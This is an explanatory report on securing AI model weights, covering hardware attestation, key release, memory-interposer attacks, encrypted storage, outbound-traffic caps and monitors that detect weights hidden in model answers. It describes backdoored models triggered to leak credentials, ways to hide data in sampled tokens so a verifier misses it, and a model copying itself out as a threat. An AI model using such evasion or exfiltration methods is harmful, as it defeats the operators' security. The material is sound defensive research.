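A fresh challenge does not prevent relaying, in which an attacker passes off another machine's report as their own. Suppose the attacker controls an unprotected machine, B, and can reach a genuine one, A. B requests the key, forwards the challenge to A and returns A's report, which is true but describes A rather than B.

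The public key from step 2 closes this gap. A's report contains the hash of A's public key, so the broker encrypts the weight key with A's public key, and B cannot decrypt it. If B substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. The defence fails if the software on A releases A's private key on request, which is one reason to check A's measurements.

### Five certificates and 64 records on the H100

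Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part of this exchange on an H100. The verifier, the program that does the checking, ran inside the confidential virtual machine.

Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique device identity key in its fuses. At start-up the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Five certificates connect that key to Nvidia:

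| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Who or what signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own local copy | Nvidia's root authority, for itself |
| Model | The driver | The root authority |
| Provisioner | The driver | The authority for that GPU model |
| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioner |
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU's device identity key |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with the local copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a complete false certificate chain, with valid signatures up to a root the attacker made.

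The verifier then checks the certificates against Nvidia's online status service. An attacker who controls the host can block these requests, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a failure. As a result, an outage at Nvidia could stop servers from loading models.

The verifier then examines the report itself, which contains 64 measurement records, each with a format, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses those versions to download the matching reference files from Nvidia. It checks the signatures on these files through a second certificate chain, which also ends in a root certificate stored locally.

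Finally, the verifier compares the records with the allowed values in the reference files. The GPU fails if even one of the 64 records does not match. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, in which it accepts work.

A match shows that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is current. The verifier downloads the references for whichever version the GPU reports, so outdated firmware can still match. To prevent this, either Nvidia has to revoke the old references or the model's owner has to set a minimum firmware version.

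### Tying the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

The H100's report covers only the GPU, while the CPU has its own keys, certificates and measurements. The security company CENSUS tried to combine the two on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100s, as it describes in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Intel runs a service that is meant to check both at once, but the combined check did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. CENSUS linked the two by hand:

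1. The client sends a challenge. A server program in the virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate for it.
2. The program obtains a signed CPU report, which Intel calls a quote. A 64-byte field in the quote holds the challenge and the hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote and its measurements. It then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
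4. The server program generates a second challenge for the GPU. It confirms that confidential mode is on and development mode is off, has the GPU attested, and returns a token with the result.
5. The client checks the token with Nvidia's attestation service and sends its work over the same connection.

The link between the CPU and the GPU is indirect. The client accepts that the GPU belongs to this virtual machine because the CPU has measured the virtual machine's software, which is supposed to request evidence only from the attached GPU. If the CPU's evidence is false, the GPU's evidence shows only that a genuine H100 exists somewhere.

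CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, and a malicious driver could tamper with the set-up of the session keys. The CPU's side of the attestation therefore has to cover the driver, for example by measuring the whole disk image that contains it.

Some measurements were also hard to interpret. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, the isolated program that signs quotes, from its source code and got the same hash as Intel. It could not do this for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines, because Intel offered no way for outsiders to reproduce it. Google provided a tool to check the virtual machine's start-up firmware, but not its source code. A client could therefore confirm that the module and the firmware were the expected versions, but could not find out what they did.

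The arrangement also depends heavily on Intel. CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, so Intel could sign a false quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely. A more ordinary risk arises when a client uses Intel's checking service, which returns a signed verdict, and does not compare that verdict with the original quote. The client is then trusting the service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found and reported to Intel a bug that showed how this could go wrong.

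### A design for three parties who distrust one another

Running a model in someone else's data centre involves three parties, and attestation has to satisfy all of them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for this.

| Party | What it contributes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Encrypted weights and the rules for releasing their key | Nobody else can read the weights |
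| Data owner | Encrypted prompts | Nobody else can read the prompts and answers |
| Service provider | Servers, storage and networks | A way to assure the others that it cannot read either |

The central component is a loader program that runs in a trusted execution environment. It decrypts the weights and prompts, runs the model and encrypts the answers. The program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Software outside the protected environment starts the loader and carries its messages, and the design is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls all of that software.

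To obtain the weight key, the loader sends the model owner's key service a signed attestation report containing a temporary public key. The service checks the report and returns the weight key encrypted with that public key. The data owner can likewise check a report from the loader before encrypting prompts for it. If the provider's front end decrypts the prompts instead, the system still protects the weights, but the provider can read the prompts.

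An attestation report identifies the loader by its hash, so all three parties need to know what program produces that hash. Publishing the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles the program could add a hidden function. The data owner cannot rule out one that records prompts if the model owner compiles it, and the model owner cannot rule out one that copies weights if the provider does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the program and compare hashes. Everything that goes into the final image has to be reproducible, including the container and the packaging.

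The design leaves open where the key service should run:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often supports attestation rules already | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account, could change the rules |
| A server that the model owner controls | The provider cannot change the rules | The owner has to build the service, check reports correctly and secure an outside connection |
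| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand the last option. CENSUS describes a related approach for disk keys, in which a virtual machine seals the key to its own measured state, so it needs no broker. This works without a network, but the owner can no longer withdraw access.

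Approved measurements have to expire. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 1 of the loader and the owner moves to version 2. If the key service still accepts version 1, an attacker can start the old loader, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. BlackLotus exploited old boot loaders in much the same way. The key service also has to refuse any loader running in debug mode, because debug mode lets an operator inspect the loader's memory.

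### The Weight Custody Manifest

Companies have begun to sell this kind of key release. Corvex (2026) says its service sends the key to the model's weights only after the model's builder has verified the server. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, announced attestation services in October 2026 and says customers can require attestation before their own key systems release any keys.

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attestation and key release. A model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a customer's server proves that it meets them. The standard is for customers who insist on running a valuable model on infrastructure they control. Without it, the builder would have only a contract to rely on.

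Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a similar exchange, in which the CPU's evidence, and the GPU's where the builder requires it, must cover a single-use challenge, a measurement of the running program and the key that will protect the transfer. The broker checks signatures, certificates, revocation and freshness before it releases the weight key. The builder can later withdraw access, which stops future releases but cannot by itself remove a key that a server has already decrypted.

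OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version tests much less. Its demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its test suite has 91 checks, which test the protocol's logic against artificial root certificates but don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence.

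A program could therefore pass all 91 checks and still accept a forged GPU report. A builder who wants to rely on the standard has to test again on the actual servers, with altered firmware, revoked certificates and reports relayed from other machines. Even those tests would not catch an attacker who signs reports with a key taken from the hardware. Help Net Security points out, and OPAQUE acknowledges, that the attacker's signature would look the same as the hardware's own.

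### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can get past these protections cheaply. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. According to The Hacker News (2025), the third attack, TEE.fail, came a few weeks after the other two.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
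| Equipment cost | About $50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | DDR4 models with SEV-SNP | Not a target | Zen 5 EPYC |
| What the device does | Redirects encrypted data in memory | Reads encrypted data | Reads encrypted data |

The list of Intel processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The researchers behind TEE.fail tested 5th-generation Xeon and Zen 5 systems.

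All three exploit a compromise in how server CPUs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the CPU does not detect when somebody puts old ciphertext back. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier protection for personal computers avoided both problems but covered only 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave it up to encrypt as much as 1 TB.

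Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover the key that certifies attestation keys on a fully updated Intel server. They needed physical access and control of the host's operating system, both of which a dishonest operator has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, which let companies dismiss the threat as a laboratory problem.

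On AMD's Zen 5, researchers extracted a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because the feature does not hide it from a device on the memory bus. The leak is serious, but the extracted key was not the CPU's own attestation key.

TEE.fail combined a forged Intel quote with a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, without breaking into an Nvidia GPU. Two applications accepted the pair, one of them a front end for a language model, and the workloads ran with no protection. The attack shows that the weakness in the link between CPU and GPU evidence, which follows from CENSUS's procedure, can be exploited in practice.

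Intel says its technology is not designed to stop physical interposers, and that TEE.fail did not change this position. It told the researchers that a microcode update cannot alter the memory encryption. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware updates. Both positions are consistent with the companies' published threat models, but they weaken the promise to customers, because a provider's own technicians may be able to get around the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which the affected CPUs lack.

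### Why a forged report passes

In simplified form, the hardware signs a report like this:

signature = Sign(private key, measurements || challenge || hash of public key)

The broker can verify that the signature was made with the private key, but not where it was made. Someone who has stolen the key can therefore produce a valid signature on an ordinary computer and fill in the other values freely.

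| Check | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Includes the broker's challenge | Passes |
| Certificate chain | Attaches the genuine certificates of the CPU that lost its key | Passes |
| Revocation | Nothing, as long as nobody has reported the theft | Passes |
| CPU measurements | Copies in the approved values | Passes |
| GPU evidence | Relays a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere | Passes |
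| Public key | Inserts the attacker's own | The broker encrypts the weight key for the attacker |

TEE.fail demonstrated a forged quote with nonsensical measurements that still received Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". That status concerns the CPU and its firmware. A broker that also compared the measurements would have rejected this quote, but it would not have rejected a forged quote that contained the approved values.

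### Physical custody, lists of approved CPUs and revocation

The attacker can impersonate a server without touching it by buying another of the same generation, extracting its key and answering the broker from anywhere. Guards at the model owner's data centre do not prevent this if the broker accepts every genuine Intel CPU.

Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that brokers also check where a machine is, or accept only particular CPUs that are known to be in secure places. Each Intel CPU has its own certificate, which a broker can use to recognise it. If a model's owner has approved 2,000 CPUs, the broker can refuse a report from any other CPU, even if the report is otherwise valid. The owner of a valuable model can usually list the approved CPUs because they know which servers run it. This is harder for the blockchain networks that TEE.fail also targeted, since many of them let anybody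 join.

With such a list, physical security matters again, because the attacker has to reach one of the 2,000 approved machines, whether in the data centre or during delivery or repair. Custody of each CPU has to begin before the operator installs it and last until the owner takes it off the list, which should happen before anyone sells or scraps the server.

Once somebody notices a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the stolen key's certificate, and brokers that check for revocation will reject any further reports signed with that key. The forged reports don't reveal the theft, so it has to be detected another way, such as from a broken seal or the broker's log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the weight key and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. The log might then show that a server requested the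 key again without having restarted.

Revocation cannot recover weights that the attacker has already decrypted. It counters individual thefts but does not fix the underlying flaw, which every CPU of the affected generations shares. Revoking a whole generation would lock out all of its honest users, so the weakness will remain until operators replace those CPUs with ones that encrypt memory differently.

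## Storing weights and limiting how they can leave

Even if a key broker checks every server correctly, the weights can still be stolen if somebody copies the key from where the owner stores it. Owners therefore also need to protect the stored weights and their keys. Encryption cannot stop an attacker who controls the server running the model, so owners also need to limit how much data can leave.

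### Two keys for one file

Owners commonly encrypt a weight file with a data key, a symmetric key of 32 bytes, and then encrypt the data key with a second key, the wrapping key. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts without revealing its keys. Saving a checkpoint takes three steps:

1. The storage software creates a new random data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
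2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the wrapped version.
3. The software stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the plaintext data key.

To load the checkpoint, a program sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. The HSM checks that the program has permission, then decrypts the key and returns it. If the owner requires attestation, only a machine that passes it receives the key.

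This arrangement makes the wrapping key quick to replace. An owner with 500 checkpoints of 1.05 TB each has to re-encrypt only the 500 data keys, or 16,000 bytes, instead of 525 TB of weights. Someone who steals one data key can decrypt only one checkpoint. The owner can also make a checkpoint and any forgotten backups of it unreadable by destroying every copy of its data key.

A hardware security module (HSM) prevents an attacker from copying the wrapping key but not from using it. Someone with an authorised program's credentials can use the HSM to decrypt one data key after another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting and logging every restored backup and giving training and serving staff separate roles.

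They also describe an attack that exploits the small size of the key. The attacker copies the encrypted weights from a backup service, which may be less well guarded than the main data centre, and then needs to take only the key from the main servers. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of 1.05 TB of weights for months does not noticeably delay the theft of a 32-byte key. Encrypting backups and serving copies with different data keys would prevent a key taken from a serving machine from decrypting a stolen backup. Rinberg and colleagues advise changing keys when a model moves from training to serving, which protects copies made before the change in the same way.

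None of this protects unencrypted copies. For example, a fine-tuning job on a shared cluster may save weights in a folder that every user can read.

### Approval by two people

A single employee with permission to export the weights can defeat all of this encryption. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models and their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest internal clearance defined in the draft. The organisation can enforce the two-person rule by using approval software or by splitting a key between people.

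The simplest split gives one person a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key. Neither number reveals the key, but if either person loses theirs, the key is gone. A slightly better scheme makes three shares, any two of which are enough. It hides the key in the equation of a straight line. Suppose the key is 42 and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97:

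share(x) = 42 + 15x

The line's slope, 15, is random and secret. The three shares are 57, 72 and 87. The holders of the first and third can work out that the slope is (87 − 57) / 2 = 15, so the line's value at zero is 57 − 15 = 42. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value from 0 to 96 at zero. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

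Two-person approval suits rare actions, such as exporting a model, restoring a backup or changing the HSM's rules, but not routine ones, such as restarting a server overnight. For routine work, a broker can release keys automatically to attested machines, while two people approve any change to the broker's list of approved software. Few employees need to read whole weight files. As RAND noted in 2024, most uses of a model don't require free access to its weights, so staff can work through interfaces that make copying difficult.

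Two people can still collude, and the NIST text that the draft builds on suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. They can also unknowingly approve the wrong thing if compromised software shows them a false request. Displaying the file's hash and its destination on a separate device reduces that risk.

### What a signature on a weight file proves

Encryption and approvals keep weights secret, but a company that downloads a public model also needs to know whether somebody has altered it. It can check this if the maker signs the model. A large model consists of many files, including settings and the table that turns text into tokens, so the maker should list the hash of each file and sign the list. Otherwise an attacker could combine genuine weights with altered settings, or mix files from two versions. The server should check the signature and the hashes before it loads any of the files,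 since some formats can run code as they load.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. If a model has no signature, they say, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Testing the model's behaviour cannot establish its integrity. ProjectDiscovery made an altered Qwen model that leaked a project's credentials only when its trigger appeared, so a tester who did not know the trigger could easily have passed the model.

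As with firmware, a valid signature proves origin but not good behaviour:

| What went wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the weights after the maker signed them | Yes |
| Somebody poisoned the training data | No, because the maker signed the resulting model |
| An insider replaced the file just before signing | No |
| A thief used the maker's private key | No, until the maker revokes the key |
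| An attacker changed the weights in memory | No, because the file is intact |

Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A signature would expose even a change that small if the attacker made it after signing.

Legitimate changes also invalidate the original signature. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance. Whoever makes such a change should sign the new version and name the one it came from, so users know whom they are trusting.

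### How long an outbound limit delays a theft

Suppose an attacker controls a server with 1.05 TB of decrypted weights, which is 8.4 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send them out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send 1.05 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 2.3 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 23 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.7 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 97 days |

Limiting outbound data to 1 Mb/s instead of 1 Gb/s gives the security team three months to notice a theft that could otherwise be over before anyone reads the alert. Rinberg and colleagues add that a leak lasting months or years may be worthless to the thief, because newer models will have overtaken the stolen one by then. They report that Anthropic already limits outbound data to protect its weights.

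The limit has to cover the combined traffic leaving all servers. If each server has its own limit of 1 Mb/s, an attacker who controls 10,000 of them can send a different 105 MB of the model from each and finish in 14 minutes. The operator should also assume that the attacker will shrink the file first. If the weights use 8 bits per parameter and a 4-bit version works well enough for the thief, the theft takes about 49 days instead of 97 under a combined limit of 1 Mb/s.

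A service with many customers cannot run on 1 Mb/s. If it sends one million tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, it needs 32 Mb/s for its answers alone. An attacker who replaced those answers with pieces of the weights would finish copying the weights out in about three days.

| Tokens sent per second | Bandwidth for the answers | Time for 1.05 TB to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 kb/s | 8.3 years |
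| 10,000 | 320 kb/s | 304 days |
| 100,000 | 3.2 Mb/s | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 Mb/s | 3 days |

Volume limits therefore work best where a model produces little output, such as internal research or a service with a few hundred users. A busy public service can double the time needed to steal the weights, from three days to six, if its server sends token numbers instead of text and a machine outside the limit converts them. A token's number in the model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits, half as much as 4 bytes of text.

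Thiergart and colleagues suggest larger reductions in outbound data. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens of thinking before a 500-token answer. Sending only the answer across the boundary would cut the outbound data by a factor of 21. Operators can also combine results before sending them or, if a program needs a lot of the model's output, move that program inside the boundary.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

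A careful attacker who has compromised a server would hide the weights in answers that read normally, because customers would soon complain if they received raw weights instead. There are usually several reasonable options for the next word in a language model's answer, and the server could choose among them to encode bits of the weights. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect and decode the answers.

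Rinberg and colleagues developed a defence that exploits the way models choose words. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each and picks the highest total. A starting value, the seed, determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. Suppose the totals at one position are:

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
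|---|---|---|---|
| large | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| big | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| huge | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

An honest server sends "large". If the log shows "big", the server has departed from the rule by a margin of 0.4, which is suspicious even though the sentence reads well.

The whole check works like this:

1. A gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
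3. It runs the trusted model over each prompt and answer together. This takes one pass instead of one per token, so it costs less than generating the answer did.
4. It compares each token with the one that the seed prescribes, and reports unlikely differences to the security team.

The server can check a small random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.

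But honest servers also produce some differences. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and when two totals are almost equal, this can change which token is chosen. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information an attacker could send using only tokens that the verifier would accept. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with answers of up to 500 tokens, the bound was under 0.5% of the unrestricted amount, a slowdown of more than 200 times. If the same bound held for the service with a million tokens a second, the theft would take about 600 days instead of three.

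The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its body gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. At a million tokens a second, a verifier that checked every token would wrongly flag up to 10,000 a second at the first rate and 100 at the second.

The bound also came from a controlled set-up. When the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly on their own machines with the same seed, only 0.2% of the points in its answers branched into different continuations. For OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini, the share was about 5%. A large commercial service may therefore give attackers more near-ties in which to hide data.

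The method also assumes that the gateway logs every answer correctly, that the verification server is honest, and that the attacker cannot influence the seeds or signal through other channels such as the timing of replies. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

### Adding up weak evidence

A single token is rarely conclusive evidence, and the 2025 work did not settle how to combine evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a monitor that accumulates evidence over many answers. The monitor first measures how often honest answers contain a token that differs from the prescribed one by more than a set margin, then looks for such answers.

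The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer. Suppose 5% of honest answers contain a difference above the margin. The monitor might multiply the score by 4.8 after such an answer and by 0.8 after any other. For an honest server, the average factor is:

0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

An honest server's score therefore doesn't tend to grow. If every second answer contains such a difference, the score passes 200 by the eighth answer. The real monitor uses seven margins at once and raises an alarm at 200. As long as the traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

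Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on four models, using streams of 250 answers. Some simulated attackers knew the seed and could confine themselves to near-ties, while others did not know the seed.

| Attacker | Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the seed | All four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100%, typically after 6 to 14 answers |
| Knew the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100%, typically after 85 answers |
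| Knew the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knew the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knew the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | None |

The monitor raised no false alarms on 1,000 test streams, but the researchers made those streams by resampling a limited set of answers, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A simpler alarm, which went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous, flagged at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attacker without the seed. The 2025 paper did not propose that alarm as a complete policy, so the comparison mainly shows that an operator needs some way to combine evidence. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

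The undetected leaks on Qwen3-30B-A3B are too slow to steal a large model but fast enough to steal an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, a service generating a million tokens per second would take almost nine years to leak 1.05 TB. But honest answers from that model averaged about 280 tokens, so 250 answers of that length could carry about 2,100 hidden bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. This makes it more important that a key on the serving machine cannot decrypt a backup elsewhere.

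Operators can also make an attack harder by protecting the random seed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a separate trusted system supply the randomness for each token, which requires an extra exchange with that system per token.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Monitoring helps only if somebody responds in time. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit that holds even when every monitor fails. Under their March 2026 draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive models in weight enclaves, which are small networks inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world.

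| Place | What runs there | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals | Only tested and signed code, in a single facility |
| Wider SL5 network | Research experiments, less sensitive models and staff access | No connection to outside networks |
| Outside | Everything else | No network path to the protected models |

Hardware at the enclave's edge would limit how fast data can leave. The limit applies whether or not an attack is recognised, so it would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out, a threat the draft includes. It works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the organisation needs, and the draft calls for other controls for cases where they aren't. The draft says theft should take unacceptably long for the attacker, but leaves the exact thresholds as an open question.

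A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, and 1.05 TB fits on a single small one. The draft therefore requires two cleared people to be present in the secure areas at all times, with interlocking doors at each entrance. It also calls for shielded racks around the systems that process protected models, because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal data.

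The rule would hinder distributed training most. Developers increasingly spread large training runs over several sites, which have to exchange results constantly. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers 1.05 TB in six hours averages 389 Mb/s, far more than a 1 Mb/s link, but six hours is too long to wait for a training program that combines results every 10 seconds. The draft's example, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning that synchronises by disk once a day. The draft acknowledges that distributed training may prove infeasible under this rule.

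Updates would be slower too. Programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every new program would have to be tested and signed before it could run there. Researchers could still experiment freely in the wider network, where the protected model could write code and have it run in confined machines. But work on the weights, such as finding out why a training run went wrong, would go through the slower process.

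### RAND's data centre with one-way links

A facility that only runs finished models can be simpler than an enclave, which has to support research and training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind.

One proposed safeguard is the data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so no software can send anything back. One diode can carry prompts in while another carries answers out. An attacker who gets malicious data in through the inbound diode cannot receive a reply through it. But data could still be hidden in the answers that leave through the outbound diode, so that diode also needs a limit on how much data it can carry.

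RAND would also divide the facility into strictly separated parts. It would use formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification) for the most important components and for the protocols between the parts. Such proofs are practical only for small systems, which is one reason the design has as few features as possible.

The drawbacks of the August design are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026) had made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March presentation on protecting an AI data centre from a state. Comer works at RAND, although the slides do not mention the August design.

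| Choice in the March presentation | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Service that tolerates delays and interruptions | Unsuitable for live chat or for agents that need quick replies |
| Fixed software and no networking | Fixes and new features wait for a planned replacement |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer ready-made parts and more engineering |
| Restricted physical inputs | New models and spare parts arrive rarely, after inspection |
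| Few people on site | Repairs take longer |

Leaving software unchanged is unusual advice, since operators normally install security patches as quickly as they can. It makes more sense in a facility where attackers have few ways to reach a flaw and could use the update process to get in. A serious flaw in the code that handles prompts would still be a problem, because prompts have to enter the facility.

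RAND says developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is based on the maturity of the components rather than experience with a complete facility.

### Would anyone accept this much isolation?

Sceptics doubt that any company would adopt these measures. AI developers earn money by answering millions of people over the internet, and in 2024 RAND itself listed the need for constant online access as a major constraint on isolation. Thiergart and colleagues reply that the most capable models may soon be worth more for automating AI research inside the company than as products. A developer could keep such a model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one. This argument depends on that forecast, and it also fails if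 a competitor sells its best model and takes the customers.

Slower research is a drawback even for a model that never leaves the company. The draft proposes keeping most experiments outside the enclave, which seems reasonable for work that needs only the model's outputs. It does not yet have a solution for training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a leading state, and say that evidence on this could change the requirement. Until that question is resolved, a developer that wants enclaves would do best to train at one site.

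Other critics think the measures would fail even if a company adopted all of them, because a determined state could recruit insiders or tamper with equipment before delivery. This objection is partly supported by the draft, according to which private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without a government's help. But an imperfect cap is still useful, because an attacker who gets into the server must either wait 97 days or carry a disk past two people, and either gives the defender another chance to notice.

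Limiting how much data can leave also fails to protect small secrets. An engineer can remember a model's design, and a description of a new training method may fit on a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting such knowledge from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and separated supply chains, with major trade-offs for the organisation.

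Isolation looks workable today for a finished model with few users and modest output, which is roughly the use that RAND recommends. It looks much harder for a developer that trains across several sites or serves the public. Such a developer can still encrypt its checkpoints, require two approvals for exports, cap total outbound traffic and verify a sample of the model's answers.

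## How protection differs on embedded devices

An embedded device is a product with a built-in computer that does a fixed job, such as a thermostat, a car's driver-assistance unit or a camera. Many of these products now run small AI models, so they hold weights that a competitor might copy or an attacker might alter. Limiting outbound data can delay the theft of a large model for months, but it doesn't protect these small ones, because a 250 KB model takes only two seconds to send at 1 Mb/s and a thief can usually buy the device in a shop.

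### A camera built around a one-dollar chip

Suppose a company sells a doorbell camera that detects whether a person is in the picture. It uses Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller (a chip that combines a processor, memory and connections to other parts). The chip has 520 KB of working memory. A separate 2 MB flash chip stores 200 KB of firmware and a model with 250,000 parameters at 8 bits each. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the microcontroller at $1.10, or 80 cents each when bought on a large reel.

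The camera starts and updates like this:

1. Before any software runs, the hardware reads the security settings from one-time-programmable (OTP) memory. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, explains that the chip stores each critical setting in eight copies and treats it as on if at least three are set.
2. The boot ROM loads the bootloader from flash and verifies its signature, using a public key whose hash is in OTP memory.
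3. The bootloader decrypts the firmware and the model into working memory, using an AES key from OTP memory.
4. The start-up code divides memory and connected parts between TrustZone's Secure and Non-secure worlds, then starts the main program.
5. To update itself, the camera downloads a signed image, verifies it, writes it to a spare slot and restarts from that slot on trial.

Encryption limits the size of the model, because the decrypted copy has to fit inside the chip. The firmware and model take up 450 KB of the chip's 520 KB of memory, which leaves 70 KB for pictures and intermediate results.

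| Camera | Counterpart on an AI server | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Read-only code in the CPU, the GPU and other chips | The camera has one chain of checks, the server several |
| Key hash in OTP memory | Key hash in fuses, as with Intel's Boot Guard | The camera's maker usually controls the whole chain |
| Bootloader | UEFI firmware and the operating system's boot loader | The camera loads one fixed program |
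| TrustZone | Hypervisor, IOMMU and confidential virtual machines | TrustZone has two worlds and does not itself encrypt memory |
| Signed update | Separate updates for the host, BMC, GPU and DPU | One image can update the whole camera |

TrustZone is Arm's method of separating trusted code, which runs in a Secure world, from the rest of the software on a chip, which runs in a Non-secure world. Every request to read or write memory carries a mark showing which world it came from, and the hardware blocks Non-secure requests for Secure data. The camera's maker could put the keys and update checks in the Secure world and the Wi-Fi code in the Non-secure world. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the Wi-Fi code could then see pictures but not read the keys.

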